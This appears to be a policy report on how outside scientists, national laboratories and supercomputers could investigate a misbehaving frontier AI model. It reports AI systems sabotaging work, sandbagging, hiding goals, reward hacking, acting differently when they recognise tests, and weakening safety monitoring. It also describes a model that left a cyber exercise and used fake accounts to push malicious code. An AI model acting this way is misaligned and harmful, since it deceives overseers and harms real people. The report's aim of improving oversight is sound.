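The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025. It has £5 million, according to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*, and offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, enough for 25 to 100 projects. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* gives a timetable of two to four weeks for an initial answer, typically two weeks to prepare a full application, and up to four more for a decision. The total of eight to ten weeks is quick for research funding but too slow for a crisis.

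Researchers with a Challenge Fund grant must report their progress and attend regular meetings with the institute. The published conditions do not mention emergencies. They could discourage researchers from helping in one, because the institute pays monthly in arrears and ties payment to reports on agreed milestones. A team that put its project aside for a month to work on an incident might go unpaid unless the institute changed the schedule.

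The Alignment Project is much larger. It funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend, and its first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000. AISI received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The first 60 projects are in eight countries, according to the government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Researchers abroad may be able to help with public evidence, but many could not get UK security clearance quickly.

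OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the money, and Anthropic is also a funder, so grantees investigating either company's models would face the same doubts about independence as the national laboratories. The network may also stop growing for a while. In February the government promised a second round for the summer, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

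UK AISI has probably been in touch with about a hundred research teams, or more, through the three programmes. Its staff help applicants improve their proposals and can advise Alignment Project teams throughout their work, so they should have a good idea of who could help with a particular problem. CAISI's staff are unlikely to know the 190 members of its consortium as well.

### Secondments and government laboratories

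UK AISI has also borrowed people from other employers. A 2024 advertisement for the institute, reposted on the job site Jobijoba, offered a post as a loan or secondment lasting 12 to 24 months. That is far too long for a surge, but former secondees who have returned to universities might be the first people worth calling in a crisis, because they would already know the institute's software and staff.

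The UK's public research bodies vary a good deal in what they could offer:

- The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) belongs to the Ministry of Defence and is used to secret work. Its chemical and biological weapons specialists could judge whether a model's instructions were dangerous, as scientists at Livermore could in the United States.
- The National Physical Laboratory is the UK's measurement institute. Its experience could help investigators to design tests that other teams can repeat.
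- The Health and Safety Executive's science centre investigates industrial accidents. It also leads one of the 20 systemic safety projects, on AI in high-hazard industries.
- The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, leads a systemic safety project on AI-made disinformation during security incidents. This could help officials to deal with false rumours in a crisis, but not to find out why a model failed.

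Ministers can redirect Dstl staff more easily than they can bring in a professor. But neither Dstl nor the National Physical Laboratory leads any of the 20 systemic safety projects, so UK AISI would need some other working relationship with them before an incident.

### Are these networks a hidden reserve?

Existing relationships could save time at the start of an incident, when officials can lose days finding out who knows what, agreeing on confidentiality and explaining their methods. An official at CAISI who needs help with a runaway agent can call METR, which has signed an agreement and whose tests the center may already use. UK AISI can call researchers whose work it has followed for a year or more.

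The objection is that lists of members and grants do not make anyone ready to respond, because the experts have not promised to be available and their employers have not promised to release them. The published terms support it, and a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) for writing benchmarks may not even cover investigating an incident.

But people often help without being obliged to, and some of the work needs little preparation. If an agent that anyone can buy starts to behave dangerously, researchers at dozens of universities can try to reproduce the fault that afternoon from their own accounts. An institute that knows them could divide the tests among them to avoid duplication, then compare the results. It could also ask some of them to look for the same fault in other companies' models.

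The networks would be much less useful if the important evidence were secret, such as a government department's access records or the weights of an unreleased model, because most of the researchers could not see it in the first week, even if the institute knew them well. In that case, CAISI would do better to approach the national laboratories and the UARCs, and UK AISI would do better to approach Dstl.

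## Do academic and laboratory scientists have the skills to investigate a failing frontier model?

University and laboratory scientists can design tests, analyse the results and trace an intrusion, which covers much of an investigation. They are weaker at explaining why a model behaves as it does, which even specialists find hard. In one experiment, a small team with access to the weights spent 160 hours on five models and judged only one correctly.

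### Eight kinds of expertise

*Building AI Surge Capacity* (O'Brien, Williams and colleagues), a study by LawAI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Cambridge ERA, sorts AI security experts into eight categories. An appendix adds a ninth, security engineering, for people who protect data centres and stored weights. The table matches the eight categories to the jobs in an investigation and counts how many of the study's seven imagined crises call for each. The study describes each sector's strengths only in general terms, so the last column is a rough judgement.

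| Category | Main job in an investigation | Crises that call for it | Who is strong or weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Reproducing the behaviour and judging whether it could happen again | 7 | All strong; laboratories mainly on weapons and the power grid |
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Examining the weights and explaining the behaviour | 6 | Companies and some universities strong; laboratories weaker |
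| Adversarial defence | Finding hidden triggers and tampering | 4 | Companies and universities strong; laboratories mixed |
| Data integrity and forensics | Securing logs and tracing contaminated data | 4 | Universities and laboratories know the methods; companies hold the data |
| Multi-agent interactions and safety | Reconstructing what several agents did together | 4 | Companies strong; universities know the theory but seldom see large deployments |
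| Engineering, hardware and monitoring | Containment, such as restoring an older version or shutting a model down | 4 | Companies strong; laboratories run large computers but not commercial AI services; universities weak |
| Systems safety and risk governance | Advising on whether a system is safe to restart | 1 | Laboratories strong; universities and companies mixed |
| Application-layer security | Blocking misuse through prompts and customer accounts | 0 | Companies strong; universities study the attacks but run no comparable services |

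Model evaluation is the only skill that appears in all seven crises, and it is probably the one that people outside the companies most often have. IFP also thinks that much of the work on tests for hidden triggers and robustness can happen outside government. Outsiders are weakest at engineering, because a team has to know the company's own systems to stop a model that thousands of businesses use or go back to last month's version.

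Among academics, LawAI sees the most promise in doctoral students and junior researchers. They work with the technical details every day and seldom own shares in an AI company. But they change jobs often, so a list of names soon goes out of date, and most have never worked in an emergency. One of LawAI's interviewees said the national laboratories have more AI expertise than people generally realise, though they too have trouble recruiting.

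Very few people are expert in both AI and a second field, such as biology or cybersecurity. LawAI found that the US government has plenty of cyber specialists, but few of them understand AI. Some of the government's remaining experts in both AI and biology work at NIST and the national laboratories, which is another reason to call the laboratories first if an incident involves a pathogen.

### What outsiders seldom see

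Most leading developers keep their weights secret, so academics usually study open-weight models, which anyone can download. Two of the main auditing experiments of the past year used Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024. The methods a researcher learns in two years of examining Llama should also work on a frontier model, but the researcher may not know which of the frontier model's behaviors are normal.

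Outsiders know even less about post-training. Developers rarely publish the examples they use at this stage or the reward system that automatically scores a model's attempts at a task. Suppose an agent hacks a supplier's website to finish a job because the reward system scored finished jobs highly without checking how the model finished them. A company engineer might suspect the cause within a day, while an academic would have to infer it from the model's behaviour. IFP notes that competition leads companies to keep much of their knowledge of frontier models secret, and that their briefings to officials tend to be general and sanitised.

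A third gap is experience with agents in real use. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how often an automated auditor's tests of coding agents could pass for real work. The tests passed 4.6% of the time when the auditor had no inside information, and 32.8% when it had real system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), tool definitions and code. Realism matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. But the more realistic tests did not significantly change how often models cheated on their tasks, so outsiders may lose less by working without these materials than the difference in realism suggests.

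Investigators would also have to search the developer's internal logs. To find the three intrusions it disclosed in July, Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts, the full records of what a model read, wrote and did. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth intrusion. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

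Few university groups have probably searched AI logs on that scale, and many could not afford to. If the 9.2 million transcripts averaged 10,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and a commercial model read them for $1 per million tokens, one reading would cost $92,000. That is a large part of a typical UK AISI grant, and the cost would be higher for agents' transcripts, which can be many times longer. The estimate also excludes the cost of running the suspect model, which needs far larger machines than most academics have. A government that calls in university researchers will therefore have to supply the computing power or ask the developer for it.

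### Experiments with planted faults

The best evidence on investigators' skill comes from auditing games. One team trains a model to have a fault, and investigators try to find it without being told what it is. Unlike in a real incident, the organisers know what the fault is.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran the easiest of the recent games, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it. They mixed these with two harmless versions. An automated auditor first produced about 2,100 test transcripts. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs and classified all five models correctly.

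The automated auditor on its own would have caught only one of the three. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended sabotage, but lost this evidence when it averaged and summarised thousands of transcripts. Bowman found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. A patient newcomer might have done the same, though Bowman also knew from past audits how an ordinary Claude model behaves.

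Concealment makes the work much harder. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of UK AISI, the non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether investigators could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides how capable it is. Three or four investigators had 160 person-hours, about a week's work for four people, to question five models and examine their internal activity. They caught one of the two sandbaggers, missed the other and wrongly accused all three harmless models.

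The investigators then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models further. They judged two of the five correctly, still slightly worse than chance. The opposing team had deliberately built models to fool them, so a fault that arises by accident may be easier to find. One team and a handful of models are also too few to estimate how often investigators would succeed. But in a crisis, similar false accusations might lead officials to shut down a harmless system.

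In a different challenge in 2025, Anthropic asked teams of human researchers to find the hidden goal of a model it had trained to keep that goal secret. It then gave an AI agent the same task. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the goal 13% of the time, and that it often failed because it became fixed on an early theory. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. They had used the same task to develop the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

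An agency without enough experts could use AI agents to audit models, since agents are easier to multiply than people. Anthropic found that human auditors vary in skill and that recruiting enough of them for a statistically meaningful experiment was nearly impossible. A government is unlikely to find recruitment easier during an emergency.

### Does access matter more than skill?

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of investigators' tools, suggests that access to a model's internals helps less than one might expect. It tested 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and each trained not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if one of its ten final guesses was right.

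The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model. The best additional tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue outside the usual conversation format, raised this to 58%. Tools for looking inside the model helped less. They raised the average success rate from about 40% to 47% on one of the easier groups of models but made almost no difference on others, and one tool reduced overall success to 22%.

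Some of these tools had produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them separately. The agent failed because it did not use a tool enough, could not tell the evidence from the noise, or did not work out what the evidence meant. These are failures of skill that human newcomers might well repeat, though the agent was a fairly small AI model and people may be better at some of these tasks.

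The hidden-goal and sandbagging games show that some kinds of access help investigators a great deal. Anthropic found that its agent could win only with both interpretability tools and a way to search the model's training data. Taylor and colleagues found that further training was the most useful method. Training on a single correct test answer brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, which made the sandbaggers harder to identify.

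A government negotiating with a developer should therefore ask for the weights and for permission to search the training data and train copies of the model. Without that permission, even very good investigators may have to guess. But an agency with full access will probably waste much of it if the people it assigns have never audited a model. Universities could start developing these skills now, because Sheshadri and colleagues have published their models, agent and test system for anyone to practise on.

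### What interpretability can do at the end of 2026

Interpretability researchers hoped for years to take a model apart, name the pieces and show how they combine to produce its behaviour. An investigator with such an account could point to the exact cause of a fault, but a complete account has proved difficult to produce. Anthropic's interpretability team announced on 3 December 2026 that it had shifted much of its effort from this aim to work that can improve safety within about 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

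Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already runs some monitors based on such tools on its working systems, though its team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. An investigator could use one to get a readable hint of what a model was processing just before it broke into a system. The hint might be wrong, so the investigator would have to test it by experiment. For example, if the translation suggested that the model was treating the target as a simulation, the investigator could rerun the task with clearer signs that the target was real and see whether the model stopped.

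Lindsey gives two reasons why this kind of work is becoming more urgent. Companies need to find the causes of real incidents, and Anthropic's interpretability researchers have recently spent much of their time on this. Models also write down less of their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

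Anyone who can read carefully can study a transcript, but as transcripts reveal less, investigators will depend more on tools that the developer's own staff can use best. This mostly puts outside investigators at a disadvantage, though academics do have some public versions of these tools. AuditBench included "activation oracles", models that describe another model's internal activity in words. With them, the agent did better than with chat alone on 8 of the 14 hidden behaviours.

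### Would outsiders be any use?

Outside scientists can contribute to an investigation despite these gaps, because much of the work does not require knowing how the developer trained its model. An incident at UK AISI this summer is a good example.

The UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

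A university statistician with no experience of frontier models could see that 43 runs are too few to measure the problem precisely. If the runs were independent, the true rate of misbehavior could be between about 11% and 35%. If a newer model then misbehaved in 4 of 43 runs, the improvement might be due to chance. The statistician could calculate how many more runs the team needed before anyone announced a fix.

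Skills in cyber forensics transfer just as well. An investigator who has traced human intruders could use a website's records to find out when each fake account appeared, what it posted and whether anyone installed the code. Knowledge of the field under attack matters too. A grid engineer can tell whether an agent's commands would have damaged a transformer or only set off an alarm.

Outsiders are also more independent. UK AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum describes the two explanations as better training and awareness of being evaluated. The difference matters to a government because better training would mean the danger has shrunk, whereas models that simply recognise tests might still misbehave in real use. With only the company's analysis, officials might not have known that the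 explanation was open to dispute.

UK AISI was not neutral either, since it had designed the exercise and connected the model to the internet. University scientists who had no part in the test and no funding from either organisation would have been more credible judges.

Sometimes just preparing for an outside review helps. While collecting material for METR, the non-profit testing group, Anthropic noticed transcripts that its first search had missed and so found the fourth intrusion itself.

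The value of an independent review depends on what the reviewers can see and whether they can publish freely. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the company's assessment for METR in October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have redacted their review or stopped its publication. It did neither, and they kept their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. But a reviewer who sees only the company's report can check its reasoning but not its evidence. In a crisis, a government would want investigators who could examine the logs themselves and publish without the developer's permission.

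### How long would newcomers need?

There is little direct evidence on how long outside scientists take to become useful, and most of it comes from companies and testing groups that were not treating the matter as an emergency. Anthropic disclosed the first three intrusions on 30 July. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the METR review as still being planned. The company reported a signed agreement on 9 September, 41 days after the disclosure, even though METR's staff already had experience with this work.

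Even a model's own developer can be slow to investigate it. UK AISI published its account of the Mythos 5 incident on 4 August, and Anthropic published its own assessment 80 days later, on 23 October. Anthropic's staff already knew the model, and the central question concerned only nine transcripts. But they were presumably also busy with the other four incidents and could have given a rough answer much sooner.

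The work would take a newcomer longer than it took in the auditing games. Bowman's two hours began after the automated auditor had finished its tests. Taylor and colleagues let their investigators prepare and check their methods before timing began. A visiting team would first have to learn the developer's software, find out what its logs record and see how the model normally behaves.

A cyber investigator or statistician could probably do useful work within a day or two of receiving readable logs. An interpretability researcher might need a week or more to adapt tools built for Llama to an unfamiliar frontier model, and much longer if the developer's engineers were too busy to answer questions. These are guesses, but an institute could check them fairly cheaply by giving a university team one of the published test models, with a fault the team did not know about, and timing how long the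 team took to find it.

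## Can a scientific supercomputer run a forensic analysis of a frontier model?

Public supercomputers in the United States and the United Kingdom have more than enough memory to run a frontier model. Developers keep the sizes of their models secret, but a model with 2 trillion parameters (weights) would need about 12 of the roughly 9,400 nodes, or separate computers, that make up Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer. Adapting the developer's software would be harder than finding the memory. Getting permission for a copy of the model and moving it securely would probably take longest.

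### Three kinds of work

Investigators could use a supercomputer to read logs, rerun the model until it repeats the behavior under investigation, or record and alter its internal activity. These jobs have quite different computing requirements.

| Work | Memory | Processors | Storage | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading logs | Enough for a trusted AI model, often one node | As many AI chips as are free, each reading different transcripts | Hundreds of gigabytes of text | Ordinary links |
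| Rerunning the model | Several terabytes for each copy | AI chips for the model, ordinary processors for the simulated computers it acts on | A few terabytes for the weights, plus new transcripts | Very fast links between the nodes that share a copy |
| Recording or altering internal activity | The same, or many times more for further training | AI chips | Up to hundreds of terabytes | Very fast links between nodes and to storage |

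Reading logs is the easiest job for a supercomputer, and it doesn't require having the suspect model on the machine. At 10,000 tokens each, the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed for Anthropic would total 92 billion tokens, or less than 400 gigabytes (GB) of text. A model the size of Llama 3.3 does about 140 billion calculations for each token it reads. If each AI chip in Isambard-AI, the University of Bristol's supercomputer, managed 300 trillion calculations a second, 100 of its 1,362 nodes could process all the transcripts in about 30 hours. A model as old as Llama 3.3 would fail to detect things that a newer one would find, so it would be more useful for initial sorting than for the final review.

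To reproduce a behaviour, investigators have to run the suspect model, often many times, because it may misbehave only occasionally. An agent also needs imitation servers to act on, and these run on ordinary processors. Some incidents involve many agents at once. Hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in July, according to *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) by Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

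Studying the model's internal activity is the most demanding job. A model processes each token in a series of layers, each passing a long list of numbers to the next. Goodfire's researchers found a pattern in such numbers that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating. They then built small detectors, called probes, that recognise the pattern as the model runs. Investigators who know which pattern they are looking for can therefore use a probe and store very little data. To search for a pattern that nobody has described yet, they have to save the numbers and analyse them afterwards.

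Investigators can also change the numbers. Suppose one pattern seems to represent the idea that a target is only a simulation. The team could suppress that pattern, rerun the task and see whether the model still attacks. This takes little extra memory, but the team needs software that gives access to each layer, which a normal chatbot service does not provide.

### A model of 2 trillion parameters

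If each of the 2 trillion parameters takes one byte, the weights need 2 terabytes (TB), or 2,000 GB. Dividing this by the memory attached to each node's AI chips gives the smallest number of nodes that could hold one copy of the model.

A running model also stores intermediate results for every token in its current task. With a common memory-saving design, a model of this size might store 0.4 megabytes (MB) per token. An agent's run of 100,000 tokens would then need 40 GB, and fifty simultaneous runs would need 2 TB, as much as the weights.

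| Supercomputer | AI chip memory per node | Nodes for the weights alone | Nodes for the weights and 50 long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier (Oak Ridge) | 512 GB | 4 | 12 |
| Aurora (Argonne) | 768 GB | 3 | 8 |
| El Capitan (Livermore) | 512 GB | 4 | 8 |
| Isambard-AI (Bristol) | 384 GB | 6 | 11 |

The last column assumes two bytes per parameter on Frontier and Aurora, because their chips cannot calculate in the one-byte number format that many AI models use. The true figures would be somewhat higher on all four machines, because the programs also take up memory. On El Capitan, the AI chips also share their memory with the ordinary processors.

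The runs would also finish in a manageable time. If each of the fifty runs generated 20 tokens a second, one copy would generate 1,000 tokens a second and complete 1,000 runs of 100,000 tokens in about 28 hours. Ten copies would take less than three hours and occupy 110 of Isambard-AI's nodes. More copies would not shorten a single run, which would take more than 80 minutes because a model generates its tokens one after another. The speed of 20 tokens a second is an assumption, and hastily adapted software might reach only a tenth of it.

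Internal activity takes up far more space than text. Suppose the model has 100 layers and each passes on 16,384 two-byte numbers per token. That is about 3.3 MB per token. Recording this activity for 100 million tokens, the output of those 1,000 runs, would take about 330 TB, while the text itself would take less than half a gigabyte.

Few investigations would need to record that much. If the nine runs in UK AISI's Mythos 5 incident were each 100,000 tokens long, recording all of them would take about 3 TB, which fits on one portable drive. A team could also reduce storage by saving only every tenth layer.

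This estimate leaves out the numbers that the model computes within each layer, which can be several times as many. It also leaves out the imitation servers, spare nodes to replace any that fail, and further training, which was the most useful method in the sandbagging experiment. Training the whole model in a standard way takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 32 TB here. That would fill 63 nodes on Frontier or 84 on Isambard-AI, not counting the memory for the training text. Training a small set of additional weights and leaving the originals unchanged needs little more memory than running the model.

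### Where the machines fit badly

Frontier and Aurora use chips that AMD and Intel designed before one-byte arithmetic became common in large AI models. El Capitan and Isambard-AI have newer chips that support it, but none of the four machines has hardware for the half-byte formats that the latest AI chips support. Investigators can convert the weights to a longer format without changing their values, but the model then needs more memory and runs more slowly.

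The model may still behave slightly differently after the conversion, because the chips round intermediate results differently. A small rounding difference can change one token, and the rest of the run may then differ too. The team could not expect to reproduce a run exactly, so it would have to compare how often a behaviour occurs on each system. It should start by running the same few thousand ordinary questions on both systems to check that the copy gives similar answers.

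Software is a bigger problem. Developers write small programs for a particular kind of chip to make a model run quickly. Google runs Gemini mainly on its own chips, which none of the four supercomputers has. Frontier and El Capitan use AMD chips and Aurora uses Intel's, so engineers would have to rewrite code made for Nvidia or Google hardware. Isambard-AI has Nvidia AI chips, but its ordinary processors use Arm designs, so some supporting programs would need changes. With the developer's help, a team might get a model running on Isambard-AI in a few days and on one of the others in a few weeks. These times are guesses. Developers that already use AMD chips could be much quicker on Frontier or El Capitan.

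The queues that scientists use to share supercomputers are also awkward for an investigation. A job normally waits until enough nodes are free. This suits a climate simulation that can run unattended for hours, but an investigator wants to question the model, read the answer and change the next test within minutes. Queues at the largest centres tend to favour very big jobs and may limit small ones to a few hours, after which the team would have to reload the weights. Operators can avoid this by reserving nodes, but somebody must have the authority to order it, and that authority differs between the American laboratories, the UK's public machines and the computers in the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing time.

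Storage is a fairly small obstacle. Frontier's file system can hold almost 700,000 TB, so 330 TB would take up about 0.05% of it. But centres limit each project's space, often to tens of terabytes, and some delete old files automatically. An administrator would have to raise the limit and turn off automatic deletion, or the team could lose evidence.

Security is the most serious problem. Frontier, Aurora and Isambard-AI serve researchers from many universities and countries, who log in over the internet. This openness is useful for science, but it makes them a poor place to store a company's most valuable secret or to run an agent that breaks into other systems. Oak Ridge's CITADEL framework, which lets researchers analyse confidential health data on its supercomputers, could be a starting point. El Capitan is on a classified network, which is much safer but keeps out most of the academics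 and company engineers who would know how to examine the model.

### Moving the weights

Copying the model is the quickest part. Large research networks reach 100 gigabits a second, and at that speed 2 TB takes 160 seconds. At one gigabit a second, which many offices have, it would take under four and a half hours.

Before a company sent its weights, its lawyers would want to settle who may see them, whether investigators may alter them, who pays if someone steals them and when the government must delete its copy. Its security staff would want to inspect the receiving system. Even if these talks took only a week, they would last more than 3,000 times as long as the fast transfer.

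The company can encrypt the weights for transfer and send the key separately. When the files arrive, the laboratory can compute their digital fingerprint and compare it with the company's to detect any damage or tampering. But encryption protects the weights only until the model runs, because ordinary AI chips need the decrypted weights in memory. An administrator with full control of the machine might then be able to copy them. Some recent chips can protect data while processing it, but engineers have to set up the software in advance.

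CSIS points out that the temporary storage that files pass through on their way to a secure machine may be easier to attack than the machine itself. The think tank also notes that the FBI has warned of Chinese attempts to steal from American AI companies, and that OpenAI has reported breaches by attackers who wanted details of its models.

Carrying the weights by hand can reduce these risks. A few portable drives can hold 2 TB, and using a courier avoids connecting a suspect model to the laboratory's network. Removing the material afterwards may be harder. A drive plugged into a classified computer normally becomes classified itself, and staff have to check results before releasing them. The company might never get the drive back, and its engineers might be unable to read the findings about their model.

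### OpenAI's models on Venado

Los Alamos National Laboratory has already received a frontier model in this way. It had worked with OpenAI to assess the reasoning of an earlier model, o1, before the two announced a partnership on 30 January 2025. The plan was to put OpenAI's latest reasoning models on Venado, a new supercomputer, and then move the machine to a classified network, where scientists from all three weapons laboratories would share it (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Microsoft was to help with the installation, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025).

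The weights arrived in May, and Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* describes OpenAI representatives bringing them in locked metal briefcases, with armed security. OpenAI had released the model, o3, to the public only in April, so waiting for it may explain part of the delay.

Scientists first used o3 on Venado for many kinds of research. On 28 August, NNSA (2025) announced that OpenAI's models were running there for national security work, and that Venado had moved to the classified network earlier in the year. Vox dates the move to August. The laboratory therefore took three to four months from the announced agreement to receive the weights, and up to 210 days to begin classified use. The whole process took longer, because the two sides must have negotiated before the announcement.

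A repeat would probably take less than these figures suggest. Nobody treated the installation as an emergency, and much of the work went into moving a whole shared supercomputer. Los Alamos now has a procedure for receiving weights, a contract with OpenAI and staff who have run its models. A second OpenAI model might arrive in days if the company agreed. A model from another developer would need its own contract and software.

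The partnership's known arrangements are about using the model, though, and there is no public sign that anyone at the laboratories may examine it, which is a large gap for an investigator. Vox reports that scientists type questions to it from their desktop computers, much as other people use ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* provides for selective review of how the laboratories use the company's models, and for safety advice from OpenAI researchers with clearances. OpenAI has not announced any right for laboratory staff to record the model's internal activity, train copies or search the weights for a hidden trigger.

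Laboratory administrators may be technically able to reach the weights because the files are on their machine, unless encryption prevents it, but the contract could still forbid it. A team at Los Alamos with only chat access could probably reproduce a behaviour but would be unlikely to explain it. The US government could fix this by adding an emergency clause to the contract, letting named staff examine the weights after a serious incident.

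Venado has enough capacity for such work. It has 2,560 Grace Hopper chips, the same Nvidia family as in Isambard-AI. If each chip has as much memory as those in Isambard-AI, the machine could hold more than fifty copies of the 2-trillion-parameter model, with fifty long runs on each copy. Weapons scientists would compete for time on the machine. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that he was surprised how quickly people came to depend on the model, and use had increased after a year, according to the laboratory's website.

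The move to the classified network also cut off several unclassified projects. Two new supercomputers, Mission and Vision, should eventually ease the shortage of computing time, and their newer Nvidia chips suit current AI models much better. Vox expected them in the summer of 2026, but NNSA (2026) now expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028.

### Working inside the developer's data centre

Investigators could avoid transferring the model by examining it on the developer's own computers, which already run it at full speed with the right number formats and software. The people who trained it also work nearby. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced several arrangements of this kind in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These are planned assessments of its models and safeguards, so they give only a rough idea of how an emergency inquiry would go.

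Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. Under OpenAI's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the team will get selected training data, records of what monitoring systems have flagged, and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and may set its own priorities within that run.

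The best reason to work on site is access to checkpoints and training records. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the point is good. Analysts who had only the final weights on a supercomputer could show that a model cheats. With a series of checkpoints and the training records, they might also find out when it began to cheat and what it was being trained on at the time.

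A developer could copy a hundred checkpoints of 2 TB each to a laboratory in about four and a half hours at 100 gigabits a second, so their size would not prevent the transfer. The training data, monitoring records and conversations with engineers would be much harder to move.

Investigators who work on site have to accept the company's control. Transluce, a non-profit that investigates how AI models behave, published the conditions it works under in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff can read models' raw written reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and tests. OpenAI provides the computers and pays for the computing but does not pay Transluce. OpenAI also approves Transluce's staff, decides on any request for further access and may ask for redactions. Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused and how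 the refusals affected its conclusions.

Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If such a model caused an AI crisis, a team working under these terms could give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but could not tell the public. A government would need better terms, or legal powers that override them. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangements but argues that they fall well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

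Goodfire's role is harder to classify. It will analyse the internal activity of OpenAI's models with its own tools, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work. Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke to Goodfire several times during the summer while staff tried to understand OpenAI's security breaches, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Even a leading developer may therefore want outside help with interpretability in an emergency. But Goodfire is not an ideal judge of OpenAI's conduct, because OpenAI has considered buying it.

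In the first days of most crises, the developer's data centre is the best place to work if the company cooperates. Investigators have more reason to use a separate copy of the model if they cannot trust the company's systems. After an incident like October's, in which agents weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring, they would want a machine the agents had never touched. A copy at a weapons laboratory is also better if the inquiry involves nuclear secrets, which staff could not take to a company's office. A government may also want its own copy so that it can repeat the developer's most important experiment before telling the public that a model is safe.

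### Renting a secured cloud

Commercial clouds offer a compromise because their data centres have the newest AI chips and several developers already run models there, so the weights may not have to be moved far. Engineers could fence off part of a data centre, disconnect it from the internet and let government investigators control who enters.

The cloud services that agencies use now do not include a model's weights. In August, OpenAI offered its GPT-5.6 models to federal agencies through a hosted service with FedRAMP authorisation, the government's security approval for cloud products (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). To examine the weights, the government would need a separate agreement with the developer, just as it would at a laboratory.

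Renting enough chips for a short inquiry would be affordable. Running ten copies of the example model for a week on 440 chips like Isambard-AI's would cost about $220,000, assuming a price of $3 per chip per hour. A cloud approved for secret data would cost more, and might not have that many chips free at short notice. CAISSI could reduce the risk of a shortage by paying in advance to reserve a fixed number.

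A secured cloud is probably the better choice when the government wants its own controlled copy of the model within days and the inquiry involves no nuclear secrets. It is less suitable when the cloud provider's independence is in doubt. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so the provider may own part of the company under investigation.

### Open-weight models as stand-ins

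Investigators who cannot get the suspect model can study a similar open-weight one. The research institute Ai2 publishes its Olmo models with the materials it used to train them. In September, it reported that Goodfire had used these to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, then test fixes that kept the useful effects of the training.

Such an experiment can show that a certain kind of training example can cause a fault, but not that it did so in another company's model, which has different training data and may be many times larger. Officials should not decide whether to shut down a frontier model based on results from a stand-in, but they could use those results to choose which tests to ask the developer for first.

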